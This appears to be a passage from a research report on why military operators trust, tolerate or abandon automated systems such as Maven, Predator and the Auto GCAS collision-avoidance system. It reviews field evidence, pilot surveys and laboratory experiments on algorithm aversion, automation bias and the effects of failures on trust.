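By 2024 about 20 people with the Maven Smart System could match the targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff and was considered the most efficient in American history. The head of the agency that runs Maven's image analysis later said the team had matched and even exceeded that performance (Breaking Defense, 2025). Both accounts are claims about efficiency, and neither includes an error rate.

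The accuracy figure made public for Maven is poor. Kane and Chaudhry report in War on the Rocks that in the corps' evaluations, as of 2024, Maven identified 60% of objects correctly and human analysts 84%. They do not break down the errors, although overlooking a tank is very different from calling a bus a tank.

The corps knew the program had weaknesses. Its deputy commander, Brigadier General John Cogbill, gave Maven a "C" at a 2024 conference and said officials would welcome any system that did better, according to AFCEA.

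The early users of Maven Smart System kept it, and many others adopted it. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and about 80,000 a year later if Palantir is right that the number doubles every six months. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense ordered that Maven become a program of record, a status the MAARS robot never reached. In the 2026 war with Iran, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

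No newer public figure for Maven's accuracy has been found. CSIS writes that performance has improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, but it gives no measurement and relies partly on Palantir's own documents. Kane and Chaudhry conclude that nobody outside the programme can tell whether the gap with human analysts has closed, widened or reversed. By 2026, the version of Maven that commanders used also included a large language model, Anthropic's Claude, which helped to generate and rank targets. The old figure comes from a test of object recognition and doesn't measure how well Claude did this.

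Users may have valued Maven more for the time it saved than for its accuracy. Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. The Pentagon's chief AI officer said that staff had moved targets by hand between eight or nine separate systems. A program that puts everything on one map saves hours even if an analyst has to correct many of its labels. An accuracy of 60% is a nuisance for an analyst who checks each label, but it becomes dangerous if analysts stop checking.

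### The Kabul airlift

In August 2021 the Air Force used a scheduling program to plan the flights that evacuated more than 120,000 people from Kabul in 17 days. Kessel Run, the Air Force's software unit, had built the program for far fewer flights. As the number of flights rose, the program had trouble loading and then went down.

In *Machine Failing*, Ding describes how the team made several fixes within 12 hours, taking account of comments from users in the air operations centre. Liaison officers passed on what those users needed, and the engineers rehearsed each change on a separate copy of the software before applying it. The general in charge of the mission later praised the program as reliable and adaptable. Ding credits Kessel Run's short cycles, in which users tried each version. The project that Kessel Run had replaced, which Lockheed Martin won in 2006, still had little contact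 with users a decade after the Air Force set the requirements.

This is good evidence that a quick repair can keep an outage from becoming a lasting problem. It is weaker evidence about trust, since planners in the middle of an evacuation had little chance to stop using the program. Ding also points out that the benefit covers a single mission. A scheduling error might have left an aircraft without a tanker and forced it to land in a country that would not accept its passengers. That would have been serious, but much less so than shooting down a friendly aircraft.

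### Why users put up with the faults

Five conditions could explain why users kept these systems: the failures killed nobody on their own side, the users had nothing better, developers worked beside them, everyone knew the faults, and a person could check the output. Not all five hold in every case.

Predator is the only one of these systems whose users lacked close contact with its developers. Its operators devised their own workarounds while known faults went uncorrected for years, and commanders still wanted it. Such contact seems to have won over Maven's first sceptics, and it got the Kabul software running again within a day, but users will evidently keep a system without it.

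Predator's faults were certainly known, because the aircraft crashed, and planners in Kabul could see that the program was down. Maven's first users also knew its weak points, because they had watched it fail in exercises. Someone who started using Maven in 2026 had only a two-year-old accuracy figure from a different version, unless the programme shared newer results internally.

Users could check some outputs more easily than others. A gunship crew could see whether Predator's video showed a convoy, but could not tell from the picture that the coordinates were wrong. An analyst using Maven can reject a false label, but she is much less likely to notice a vehicle it missed unless she searches the whole image, which is the work Maven is meant to save her.

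All three systems were at least roughly safe for the side using them. When Maven mislabels something, the people most at risk are those near the target, who have no say in whether the Army keeps the program. But being safe for its own side is not enough for a system to be kept. SWORDS never hurt anyone, yet commanders lost confidence in it, presumably because they could imagine the next fault killing one of their own soldiers. Fear of future failures may matter more than the harm already done.

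The main difference between the systems that users kept and those they tried to leave is whether users had an alternative. Some units asked for a rival program sold by Palantir instead of DCGS-A, the Army's intelligence software, even though DCGS-A had traits that should have led users to forgive its faults. Its crashes killed no friendly soldiers, its faults were well known, and analysts could check its results. Predator had no rival that could send live video all day without risking a crew. A general who gives a system a "C" and says that he would take anything better has not forgiven its faults, and his unit's use of the system could fall quickly when a competitor arrives.

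### What defenders of testing can reply

All of these systems were tested before they went to war. Predator had a two-year demonstration and repeated assessments. Maven's managers hired a company to test it continuously, and the exercises served as operational tests every few months. Kessel Run's users tried each version as it appeared. The cases are evidence against holding a system back until it passes one large, formal test at the end, but they offer much less support for skipping testing. The Maven exercises closely resemble the continuous testing that the National Academies' committee recommended.

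Heavy use also does not prove that users trust a system for good reasons. An analyst in a war may accept Maven's labels because she trusts it too much, or because her commander has built the operation around it. Operators who switched algorithms off during an exercise are good evidence against over-trust, but they had time to check the output and engineers to ask. Army leaders hope that Maven will let a unit choose or dismiss 1,000 targets in an hour. If 20 people shared that work, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. Outsiders do not know how often analysts overruled Maven in the Iran campaign, and that figure would be better evidence of their trust than the number of user accounts.

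This is harder to judge because the corps's commander assessed the project by how efficiently it handled targets. By that measure, a cell that accepts every suggestion looks better than one that takes time to reject the bad ones, unless someone also counts the mistakes.

Like SWORDS and DCGS-A, these cases are a biased sample because they were chosen for their outcomes. Probasco interviewed people who had built or used the system, and says she chose it as a success story. Researchers rarely write case studies of units that tried an early AI program, disliked it and went back to their old methods. The drones come closest to a fair sample, since several types went to war early and the services kept them, but Haulman's list includes only drones that saw combat.

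Users can stay within a system's limits only if they know what they are. Predator's operators learnt many of its limits by losing aircraft, which was tolerable because each cost $2.5 million and carried no crew. In a later annual report, DOT&E objected to buying many copies of a system before testing is complete, because fixing problems then costs more and troops receive equipment whose limits nobody has objectively defined. In the 2004 fiscal year, the office sent Congress full reports on 14 systems, seven of which it found unsuitable.

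The same annual report that criticised Predator also describes THAAD, a missile that destroys ballistic missiles by hitting them. The Army wanted to field an early version quickly, and the programme cut back ground testing and quality control to keep to an optimistic schedule. Its first six attempts to intercept a target failed. An expert panel concluded in 1998 that the programme had "rushed to failure", and DOT&E put the resulting delay at several years. THAAD had no operators yet who could lose trust in it, and the programme spent those years making the missile work, so cutting back tests can evidently delay a programme even when users' trust plays no part.

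## What pilots and officers say about trusting automation

The histories of Patriot, Predator and Maven mostly record what units did, so readers have to guess from that behaviour how far operators trusted the systems. Researchers asked operators directly about their trust in one military system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), first during testing and then for several years after fielding. Auto GCAS takes control of a fighter aircraft that is about to hit the ground, pulls it up, and hands control back to the pilot. The US Air Force began installing it on F-16s in September 2014.

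Pilots sometimes fly working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or have passed out from a tight turn. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 fatalities, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) follows fixed rules and is not AI in today's sense. But it is a good case for studying whether people will tolerate a machine that acts on its own, because it overrides a trained pilot in flight without the pilot's approval, and pilots can switch it off.

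### How the system decides to act

In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014) describe how the software keeps an aircraft from hitting the ground. It locates the aircraft on a digital terrain map, predicts its path and compares that path with the ground ahead. If a collision is imminent, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot as soon as the danger has passed.

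The hard part was deciding when the system should take control. In 1997 the developers ran flight tests in which pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they reached their comfort limit. The pilots then rated their anxiety, so the developers could tell whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. Pilots accepted a recovery if it began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a hard pull-up could still avoid the ground. They felt that any earlier recovery was interference.

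At 900 kilometres an hour, an aircraft covers about 375 metres in 1.5 seconds. Every error in the map, the aircraft's measured position and the software's prediction has to fit within that margin. Otherwise the system will act earlier than the pilot wants or too late to save the aircraft.

The same figure rules out a system that only gives warnings. Even an alert pilot needs at least two seconds to reliably begin a proper recovery, so a warning that leaves enough time always comes earlier than pilots want. Niedober and colleagues report that existing ground-warning systems gave so many unwanted warnings that pilots turned them off, a clear case of disuse. A warning also cannot help an unconscious pilot. A Pentagon safety council studied fighter and attack aircraft in 2005 and 2006 and found that the rate of these crashes had not changed despite numerous warning systems.

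### Why preventing crashes came third

The developers ranked three design rules. The system must first do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft, then stay out of the pilot's way, and then avoid the ground. Putting ground avoidance last makes sense even though the system is meant to prevent crashes, because pilots can switch off a system that gets in their way.

Suppose that one version of the software would prevent 98 crashes in 100 but steps in so early that a quarter of pilots fly with it off. If those pilots crash as often as the others, it prevents about 74. A version that would prevent only 90, but that everyone leaves on, prevents 90. (These numbers are invented, apart from the 98%, which is the share of past crashes that the developers designed Auto GCAS to prevent.)

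The ranking makes the link between trust and adoption part of the design. The 1997 flights were also an unusual test because the developers measured the pilots' tolerance, not the software's performance, while they could still design the software around the results. With Patriot, by contrast, the Army had assumed that operators would catch the software's mistakes and never checked whether they could.

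### What the test pilots said

In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Lyons, Ho and colleagues studied 15 experimental test pilots who had flown with Auto GCAS. The pilots answered an online questionnaire about their first impressions of the system, their experience with it and their reasons for trusting or distrusting it. The researchers then interviewed each pilot for 20 to 60 minutes and looked for common themes.

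The pilots cared most about false alarms. They did not want an automated system interfering during a mission, and they became much more accepting once they saw that this one rarely would. Their trust also rose when they saw in tests how reliably the system prevented crashes. They liked the recovery manoeuvre because it was the one they had been trained to fly. They also liked the pair of arrowheads on the display that move toward each other as the system gets closer to acting, because it let them see a recovery coming. Experiments outside the military also find that false alarms damage trust.

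Koltai, Ho and colleagues seem to report on the same group in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*. Most of the pilots strongly agreed that they trusted the engineers and managers behind Auto GCAS. Their good opinion of these people raised their trust in the system before they had flown with it. The National Academies' committee described crews who similarly accept a new aircraft because they trust the service's testers.

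The researchers also used Sheridan's ten-level scale to ask how much automation the pilots would be comfortable with in Auto GCAS. About two thirds chose level 7, at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the person what it did. That is roughly one level above Patriot's automatic mode. These pilots evidently accepted a great deal of autonomy for a brief manoeuvre that they would have flown themselves, in a situation where they might be unable to act. This does not show that they would accept as much from a system that picks targets.

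But test pilots are not typical users. This group had worked with Auto GCAS for a median of two and a half years, and doubting new equipment is part of their job. Niedober and colleagues found similar scepticism among 15 of the system's engineers, whom they asked to plot their trust against the system's actual capability. On average, the engineers trusted it too little at first. Their trust came closer to matching its capability as test results came in, but they remained slightly too sceptical. The researchers warned that pilots who didn't know the system might resist it.

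Testing had to overcome distrust that pilots already felt before Auto GCAS reached ordinary squadrons, so the distrust did not come from a failure in use. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides on why crews reject automation, describes "fierce resistance from the pilot community". In Space Daily's *NASA Supported Collision Avoidance System Saves Unconscious F 16 Pilot*, Mark Skoog, a NASA engineer who worked on the system, also recalled early opposition from fighter pilots.

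### What happened in the squadrons

The Air Force ran a four-year study after the system entered service. *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) reports that researchers planned visits to bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea, and sent out a large survey in April 2015. By 2018 they had sampled about 500 F-16 pilots and 70 pilots of the newer F-22, according to slides published by the National Academies.

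From the first year's interviews, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) concluded in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* that F-16 pilots generally received the system well and trusted it about as much as it deserved. Their trust changed with its performance, including the lives it saved, and many kept a healthy scepticism. The resistance the developers had feared seems to have been mild by then.

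Some pilots blamed the system's faults on hardware. This probably protected their trust, because a bad sensor in one aircraft is no reason to doubt the software in the others. The models that represent trust as a running count would treat the same event simply as a failure. If the fault were actually in the software, though, pilots who blamed the hardware would trust the software too much.

The researchers had not expected to hear that activations did not harm pilots' reputations. When Auto GCAS saves an aircraft, it also reveals that the pilot was about to hit the ground. Some people told Koltai and colleagues that crashes into the ground "weed out the weak", so a pilot might well have preferred to fly with the system off.

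Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Auto GCAS saved two pilots within four months of fielding, one of them over Syria. But of 142 F-16 pilots who answered a survey, only 17 (about 12%) had ever had the system activate. The others must have based their trust on training, test results and what they heard from colleagues.

This suggests how a rarely used system might still build a record, since a whole force can learn from one success if people hear about it and believe it. A save by Auto GCAS is also easier to recognise than a correct decision not to fire, because the pilot would very probably have died without it. ASASI lists visibility, interviews with pilots and a design that developers revised in stages among the things that built trust in Auto GCAS.

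Engineers also used the field study's results to improve the system. According to the National Academies slides, people had known very little about how the system activated outside tests. So even after three decades of development, there was still much to learn from ordinary use, as advocates of early fielding would expect.

Over-trust was a concern from the beginning. Lyons and colleagues worried that pilots who believed the system would always save them might fly more aggressively. The arrowheads give pilots a good reason to trust the system, but they could also encourage this behavior because they show how near the ground the aircraft can safely go. After a year of use in the squadrons, Ho and colleagues also thought the arrowheads might change how pilots flew.

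### Sixteen pilots, and those who came too early

Auto GCAS has saved 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, according to *Auto GCAS*, a page by the F-16's maker, Lockheed Martin. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* reports that it also saved three F-22s, including one whose pilot became disoriented over Alaska in June 2020. The F-22 has a single seat, so that makes 16 pilots in all. The Air Force Research Laboratory's page gives a slightly lower count of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Before fielding, an official expected the F-16 version to save 14 aircraft and 10 people over the rest of the F-16's life, DefenceTalk reported, and it has already saved more people than that.

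The Air Force could have had many of these benefits earlier. Niedober and colleagues date the first version of Auto GCAS to 1984, 30 years before the Air Force fielded the system. That version worked only in limited flight conditions and used a radar altimeter to measure the aircraft's height above the ground. Engineers had added the digital map by 1992, but until 1997 the Air Force treated Auto GCAS as a safety aid for other flight tests, never as a main subject of research.

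In 1996 the money ran out. The developers looked abroad for partners, and Sweden joined them for the 1997 tests that produced the 1.5-second rule. By 1998 they had flown a version that worked throughout the aircraft's normal range of flight. The Pentagon and the Air Force evaluated it in 2000 and 2001, but the decisive push came only in 2003, when the secretary of defense ordered the services to halve their accidents. The safety council then calculated that fighters could not meet this goal without Auto GCAS, and put up $2.5 million, about the price of one Predator, to start the final programme. More flight tests followed from 2008 to 2010, and the system did not reach production aircraft until 2014.

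If the Air Force had begun fitting the system straight after the 1998 tests, and had taken three years as it did later, squadrons would have had it in 2001 instead of 2014. Since 2014 the system has saved at least one F-16 a year on average. At that rate, it would have saved roughly a dozen more aircraft over those 13 years, and probably most of their pilots. The true number could be well above or below this, since the 1998 version still needed work and the Air Force's flying has changed. Two F-16 pilots died in ground collisions in the last two months of 2014, as the Air Force was starting to install the system.

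Testing was not the main cause of the delay, though the case is a strong example for people who say that delay has victims. Dedicated flight tests and evaluations took place in at most seven of the 30 years, and produced both the rule that made the system acceptable and the evidence that it worked. For much of the remaining time, the programme lacked money or a sponsor. Koltai and colleagues found that combat systems often took priority over safety systems, and that some decision-makers still believed good pilots don't crash. Advocates eventually promoted Auto GCAS as an improvement in combat ability as well as safety.

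Distrust among the people who paid for Auto GCAS may therefore have held it back longest. More tests would not have done much to persuade officials who thought good pilots didn't need the system. The case for waiting longer to earn pilots' trust was weak after 2001, because the nuisance problem had largely been solved by then.

Auto GCAS's success on the F-16 may also have helped the F-35, which received the system seven years ahead of schedule, according to the Mitchell Institute's *Air Force F-35s Are Getting Ground Collision Avoidance Tech 7 Years Early*. If the F-16's record was part of the reason, the work that made Auto GCAS trustworthy on one aircraft also saved time on another. That would be the opposite of distrust spreading from one system to another, and the simple inequality leaves it out as well.

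### Whether stated trust predicts use

Surveys matter to the argument from speed only if operators act in line with their answers. The best evidence of this from Auto GCAS is indirect. *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019) used the survey of 142 active-duty F-16 pilots to test a standard model of technology adoption. In this model, people who find a system easy to use consider it more useful, and people who consider it useful use it more. The paper found a medium-sized link between ease and usefulness and a strong link between usefulness and use.

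A pilot might consider Auto GCAS useful without fully trusting it. The pilots also reported their opinions and their use of the system in a single questionnaire. Pilots who like the system may exaggerate how much they use it, and those who have got used to leaving it on may decide that it must be useful. Flight records showing who switched the system off, and when, would resolve much of this uncertainty.

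*Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* describes an Army experiment in which researchers both questioned soldiers and observed their behaviour. Crews of armed robotic vehicles reported low to moderate trust. Even after substantial training, they did many tasks by hand and were slow to adopt the automated features. This behaviour was consistent with their reported trust, but low trust did not necessarily cause it. The researchers suggest that the technology was immature and entirely new to its users, which could explain both the low trust and the manual work.

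The experiment also suggests that it is much harder to order operators to depend on a system than to order them to use it. The soldiers used the vehicles because the Army assigned them the task, and they still found ways to avoid the automation. A commander could require pilots to leave Auto GCAS on, and that would work, because they don't have to do anything else. An analyst ordered to use a decision aid, however, can open the program each morning and then do the work the old way, and the login figures would still show regular use.

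Leaving the choice to crews can also be dangerous, because failing to use automation can kill the people on board, just as trusting it too much can. The ASASI slides cite the crash of an Army Black Hawk helicopter that killed seven Marines and four Louisiana guardsmen, and raise the question of why there was such reluctance to use its automation.

### Officers, the public and imagined systems

Most surveys about military AI ask people to judge systems they have never used. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, has run several with officers at the American war colleges. He found that their trust in military AI depends on how the military would use it, including whether a person oversees it. This is an encouraging sign of calibrated trust, at least in survey answers.

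Lushenko, with Sarah Kreps and others, has also surveyed the American public about AI in armed drones, surgery, policing and other fields. They found that people can be more willing to see AI used than to trust it, and called this a trust paradox. This is less paradoxical if the alternative is worse, as it was for Predator's users. A respondent who distrusts an AI surgeon may still prefer it to a long wait, so a low trust score would be a poor way to predict whether people will avoid using AI.

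Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a larger experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft and could change their answers after advice from a person or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. People who knew a little about AI were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most.

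The participants were members of the public, and no lives were at stake. But if the pattern holds for soldiers, a short introduction to AI could take a sceptical operator past calibrated trust to over-trust. This is also a reason to give operators test results for the specific system they will use, since they won't learn where that system fails from general familiarity with AI.

Professional experience may also affect whether distrust spreads between systems. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms*, a 2024 account of research by Lyons, reports that one unreliable drone did not lower fighter pilots' trust in similar drones, contrary to the earlier evidence. Fighter pilots may judge each machine by its own record, much as F-16 pilots blamed faults on one aircraft's hardware. If so, an unreliable system lowers trust in other systems less than the earlier illustration assumed, which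 slightly weakens that part of the case for testing.

*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) studies a newer kind of system, in which pilots direct drone wingmen with the help of automated recommendations. It still describes trust, and its effect on pilots and missions, as a key research gap.

None of these surveys follows a group of operators through a serious failure of a system they depended on. The research on Auto GCAS comes closest because it followed the system for years, but the system has mostly succeeded. Wang and colleagues (2025) also looked at routine operation, reviewing more than 200 hours of test flights, from 2021 to 2023, by an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot. An F-16 pilot can honestly say that he would switch Auto GCAS off if it ever flew a colleague into a hillside, but he is guessing. He may not know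 how long he would leave it off, which is the figure most needed to assess the argument from speed.

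## Experiments on how a failure changes trust and use

Surveys about a system that mostly works reveal little about what a failure would change, so psychologists make systems fail on purpose. In the usual experiment, people do a task such as searching pictures for a target, with advice from an automated aid that has a known error rate. The researchers choose when the aid gives wrong advice, then compare people's trust and behaviour before and after the error.

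Besides asking for trust ratings, researchers may record whether people follow the system's advice, how much of the underlying data they check first, or whether they take over and do the job by hand. Lee and Moray's study of a simulated juice plant, described earlier, is an early example. For his thesis, Lee ran four experiments with such a plant and recorded both the operators' trust ratings and their choices between automatic and manual control.

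The measured loss of trust depends on how and when researchers ask about it. In Webb and colleagues' firefighting game, a robot refused to help, and players who got no explanation cut their trust ratings almost in half immediately afterwards. But a longer questionnaire they completed before and after the whole game showed a fall of only about 9%. By the end, they had worked with the robot again for several minutes. A survey of a crew months after an accident would probably also miss the largest drop in trust.

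### The camouflaged soldier

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students looked at slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby Army post, and said whether each one showed a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also gave an answer.

At first the students considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers explained why it might err. That explanation led students to trust and rely on the aid more, even when the trust was unwarranted.

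If testers find out why a program makes mistakes, they can tell operators before the first mistake happens, and the operators may be less likely to give up on it. But in the experiments, the explanation also increased trust in aids that were not good enough. Telling an analyst that shadows confuse a program in towns may reassure her without helping her decide when to ignore it. She also needs to know that it gets only 12 out of 20 labels right there. A language model can produce a plausible reason for almost any answer, so its explanations might also raise trust without making it more accurate, although these studies did not test that.

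### Betting on the worse forecaster

The best-known experiments are about forecasting. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) reported five studies with a total of 2,367 participants. In three, participants used application files to predict how well business students would do. In the other two, they ranked American states by number of airline passengers. A statistical model did the same tasks with the same information.

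In four of the studies, the researchers divided participants into groups. Some watched the model make 10 or 15 forecasts and learned the right answer after each one, some made forecasts themselves, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's, usually their own but in one study an earlier participant's.

The model was better in every study. People made 15–29% more error than the model with the students and nearly twice as much with the airline passengers. But participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it. Their average confidence in it in the first study was about 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.0 among those who had seen no forecasts. Of the participants who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better overall, and even they chose it less often than people who had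 never seen it perform. (In one of the four comparisons this last difference was too small to rule out chance.)

Participants were more forgiving of human mistakes than of the model's. Seeing a person's errors reliably lowered confidence in that person in only one study, the one in which the person was someone other than the participant. Participants also seemed more willing to bet on the model over a stranger than over themselves, although this compares people from different studies. If the same is true in a headquarters, an analyst who compares a program with her own judgement may stop using it sooner than a commander who compares it with his analysts.

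Self-confidence affected use separately from confidence in the model. One study paid some participants for any forecast within 20 percentile points of the truth, which made the task feel easier. They were about as confident in the forecasting model as the other participants but more confident in themselves, and they chose the model less often. Gao and Lee's model would predict this result.

Many participants still chose the model after seeing at least ten forecasts, most of them wrong by some amount. The results therefore don't show that people abandon a machine after a single mistake, although they are sometimes read that way. In the largest study, among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast, 63% bet on it if they had not seen it perform and 55% if they had, a modest drop.

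Some of the lost confidence was also justified. Participants who had seen no airline forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right. Those who had seen the model's forecasts expected 15, and the true number was 6. Seeing the forecasts made their expectations more accurate but their decisions worse, because they did not become equally realistic about their own ability. A test report for operators might therefore be more useful if it gave the error rate of people doing the same job alongside the software's.

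The researchers had obtained weaker results in some earlier, similar studies, so they repeated the first airline study with 1,036 people and found the effect again.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm appreciation* that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. This is compatible with *Algorithm Aversion*, which, they point out, is about what happens after people see an algorithm make mistakes, although others have cited it as if it were about how often people use algorithms in general. Participants in the forecasting studies who had seen no forecasts also had more confidence in the model than in people. New users may well begin with a favourable view of a program, which gives them more trust to lose.

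### Early failures and late ones

*Misuse of automation* (2010), by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey of the Berlin Institute of Technology, came closest to following users during and after a failure. It reported an experiment in which 88 engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a spacecraft. When something broke, an aid diagnosed the fault and offered to repair it. The student could check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs before accepting or rejecting it.

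The students practised for about four hours without the aid, and only those who passed a test on another day could continue. The researchers told them that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should always check it.

The aid then gave half of the students a wrong diagnosis at the start. After that, it was right either 5 or 20 times in a row before it gave everyone a wrong diagnosis at the end. The researchers analysed how trust changed over time in the two groups that had the run of 20.

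The early mistake sharply reduced trust, and the effect was still visible after five correct diagnoses. Trust recovered slowly over the next ten but never reached the level of the group that had not yet seen a mistake. That group's trust rose until it saw its first mistake, after 20 correct diagnoses, and then fell to slightly below where it had started.

A late first failure can therefore also damage trust badly. The running count described earlier does not easily explain this. Someone who starts with a count of 8 good and 2 bad, and then sees 20 successes, would have to weigh one failure more than five times as heavily as a success for trust to fall below its starting level. The students who had already seen a failure lost less trust at the end, although they had seen the same 20 successes. Perhaps a long perfect record leads people to expect perfection, so the first failure shocks them.

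An early failure does more harm over the whole period of use than a late one, because people's trust is lower for the rest of that period. It is unclear whether people also take longer to recover from an early failure, since the experiment ended with the late failure and nobody measured the recovery from it. Sanchez found in a Georgia Tech thesis, *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid*, that earlier researchers had almost completely ignored how errors are spread over time.

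The students' behavior was more encouraging than what they said. Those who had seen an early mistake checked 97.4% of the information they needed to verify each diagnosis, compared with 92.0% among those who had not. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of the 44 students who had seen an early mistake accepted it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. The number of correct diagnoses in a row before that final mistake made no clear difference.

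The early failure made these students trust the aid less and improved their judgement. They kept using it, partly because the experiment gave them no easy way to stop. This complicates the argument that testing speeds adoption, because that argument treats a failure in users' hands as a setback. A failure that operators see during training or an operational test, where it hurts nobody, may be useful.

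### Whether failures weigh more than successes

On average, a failure lowers trust by more than a success raises it. Reichenbach and her colleagues found this both in people's trust ratings and in how much they checked the system. *When Robots Say No* cites similar results from an experiment by Alhaji and others, in which people worked with a physical robot. Their trust rose a little at each measurement while the robot worked well and fell by more after each mistake.

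*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) shows that the effect of an aid's failure or success on trust depends on whether the person's own answers are right. Participants had to recognise pictures they had seen before. In each of 40 trials, they gave an answer, received the aid's recommendation, gave a final answer and rated their trust. Failures changed trust more than successes did. A failure reduced trust more when the participant's final answer was wrong, and a success raised trust more when their initial answer had been wrong.

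An operator who catches a program's mistake in time may therefore lose less trust in the program than one who acts on the mistake. This could help explain why Maven's first users tolerated so many errors, since they could correct a false label before it did any harm. The same result suggests that users give an aid little credit for answers they would have got right anyway, so they may be slow to trust a program that handles only the easy work.

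People vary widely around the average, as they did in the models of trust discussed earlier. Some of these differences may not appear until something goes wrong. In the firefighting game, players' general attitudes to robots were almost unrelated to their trust in the robot before it refused to help. Afterwards, players with more negative attitudes trusted it less, although the link was moderate and there were only 38 players. A unit that willingly accepts a new system may still include several people who will turn against it after its first failure.

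### Mistakes that a person would not make

Some errors reduce trust more because they look stupid. In two target-detection experiments, psychologists varied which pictures a detection aid got wrong. For some participants, it made mistakes only on pictures that people also found difficult, while for others it made mistakes on easy ones.

Participants who saw the aid make mistakes on easy pictures trusted it less and disagreed with it more often on the difficult ones, where they most needed help. They also became more inclined to say that a target was present, and they performed worse overall than people whose aid made only difficult mistakes. Apparently they assumed that an aid that missed an obvious target would be very poor at finding a hidden one.

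Software doesn't necessarily find the same pictures hard as people do, and it may miss an obvious truck after picking out three hidden ones. An officer who can't find a tank in an open field is unlikely to find one in a wood, but users who judge software as they would judge that officer will give up help that they ought to keep.

This is probably a bigger problem for AI than for the simple automation in most of these experiments. It also makes a single accuracy figure a poor guide to whether operators will accept a program. If two programs each label 85% of images correctly, but one makes nearly all its mistakes on blurred images and the other on clear ones, users will probably give up the second more readily. Testers could warn developers about this before fielding by having ordinary operators sort the errors by how obvious they look. The psychologists who ran the experiments also recommended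 telling operators an aid's specific limits.

### False alarms and misses

An aid that searches for targets can report one that is not there (a false alarm) or overlook one that is (a miss). In principle, many false alarms should make people respond more slowly to an alarm or ignore it. Many misses should instead make them stop assuming that there is no target when the aid is silent, and go back to searching for themselves.

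Early experiments found that false alarms mostly affected how people responded to alarms, while misses mostly affected how they responded when the aid was silent. Later work found that false alarms also made people less willing to depend on the aid when it was silent, while misses still affected only their response to silence. False alarms harmed people's performance at least as much as misses did, even on a second task done at the same time. The usual explanation is that, as with the boy who cried wolf, people lose trust in the whole system.

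False alarms may well reduce use more than misses do in general, but the difference seems to depend on the task and on who else is giving advice. In the experiments with easy and difficult pictures, misses and false alarms did similar damage. In a mine-detection task where people had both a human adviser and an automated one, the rate of false alarms made no difference to trust in the automation.

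The difference is likely to be larger in the field than in the laboratory, where an experimenter can reveal every miss by showing the right answer. An analyst who checks a building that a program has marked as a target soon sees that it is a barn, but she may never learn about a launcher that the program overlooked. Users therefore judge the program on a record that is much more complete for false alarms than for misses.

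This gives developers a bad incentive if they care only about adoption. Most detection software can be set to report fewer targets, which reduces false alarms but increases misses. Users would probably prefer this setting and use the software more, so the change would look like an improvement if judged by usage alone. The developers of Auto GCAS made a similar trade, but they could estimate the crashes they would fail to prevent. Without a test against known targets, a software team cannot know how many more targets its software will miss.

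### Whether distrust spreads

In the experiments on easy mistakes, distrust of a single aid spread from one kind of picture to another. It is less clear whether distrust also spreads to other aids nearby. In a 2009 study by Keller and Rice, people did a simulated flight task in which several automated aids monitored the gauges. They treated a perfectly reliable aid much like the unreliable ones beside it, as if all the aids were one system.

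Biswas and Richardson, in the work described earlier, also found that one system's failure lowered trust in others, both among AI assistants and among unrelated algorithms. However, the fighter pilots in Lyons's study did not trust similar drones less after one proved unreliable. The pilots' experience may explain the difference, but so may the equipment. A pilot can easily see which of several drones went wrong, while it takes more effort to track the reliability of each gauge on a panel.

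If that is right, designers can limit the spread of distrust by showing which component produced each result. Maven's first users could hardly have switched off individual algorithms if every label on the map had looked the same. When a program merges many models' results into one ranked list, one bad model could lead users to abandon all of them.

### People who follow a machine that has just failed

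Robinette and colleagues reported a counter-example from the Georgia Institute of Technology in 2016. A robot guided participants to a room, but guided half of them badly. A few minutes later, smoke filled the hallway and an alarm went off. All 26 participants followed the robot towards an unfamiliar exit, including those it had guided badly. In smaller follow-up trials, most participants did not leave the way they had come in, even when the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit.

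This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people readily abandon a system after one failure. The participants may have thought that the robot was made for emergencies, or that somebody responsible had put it there. Under stress, following clear directions is also easier than working out a route. None of these reasons requires much trust. A small experiment with a staged fire cannot show how often soldiers would behave this way.

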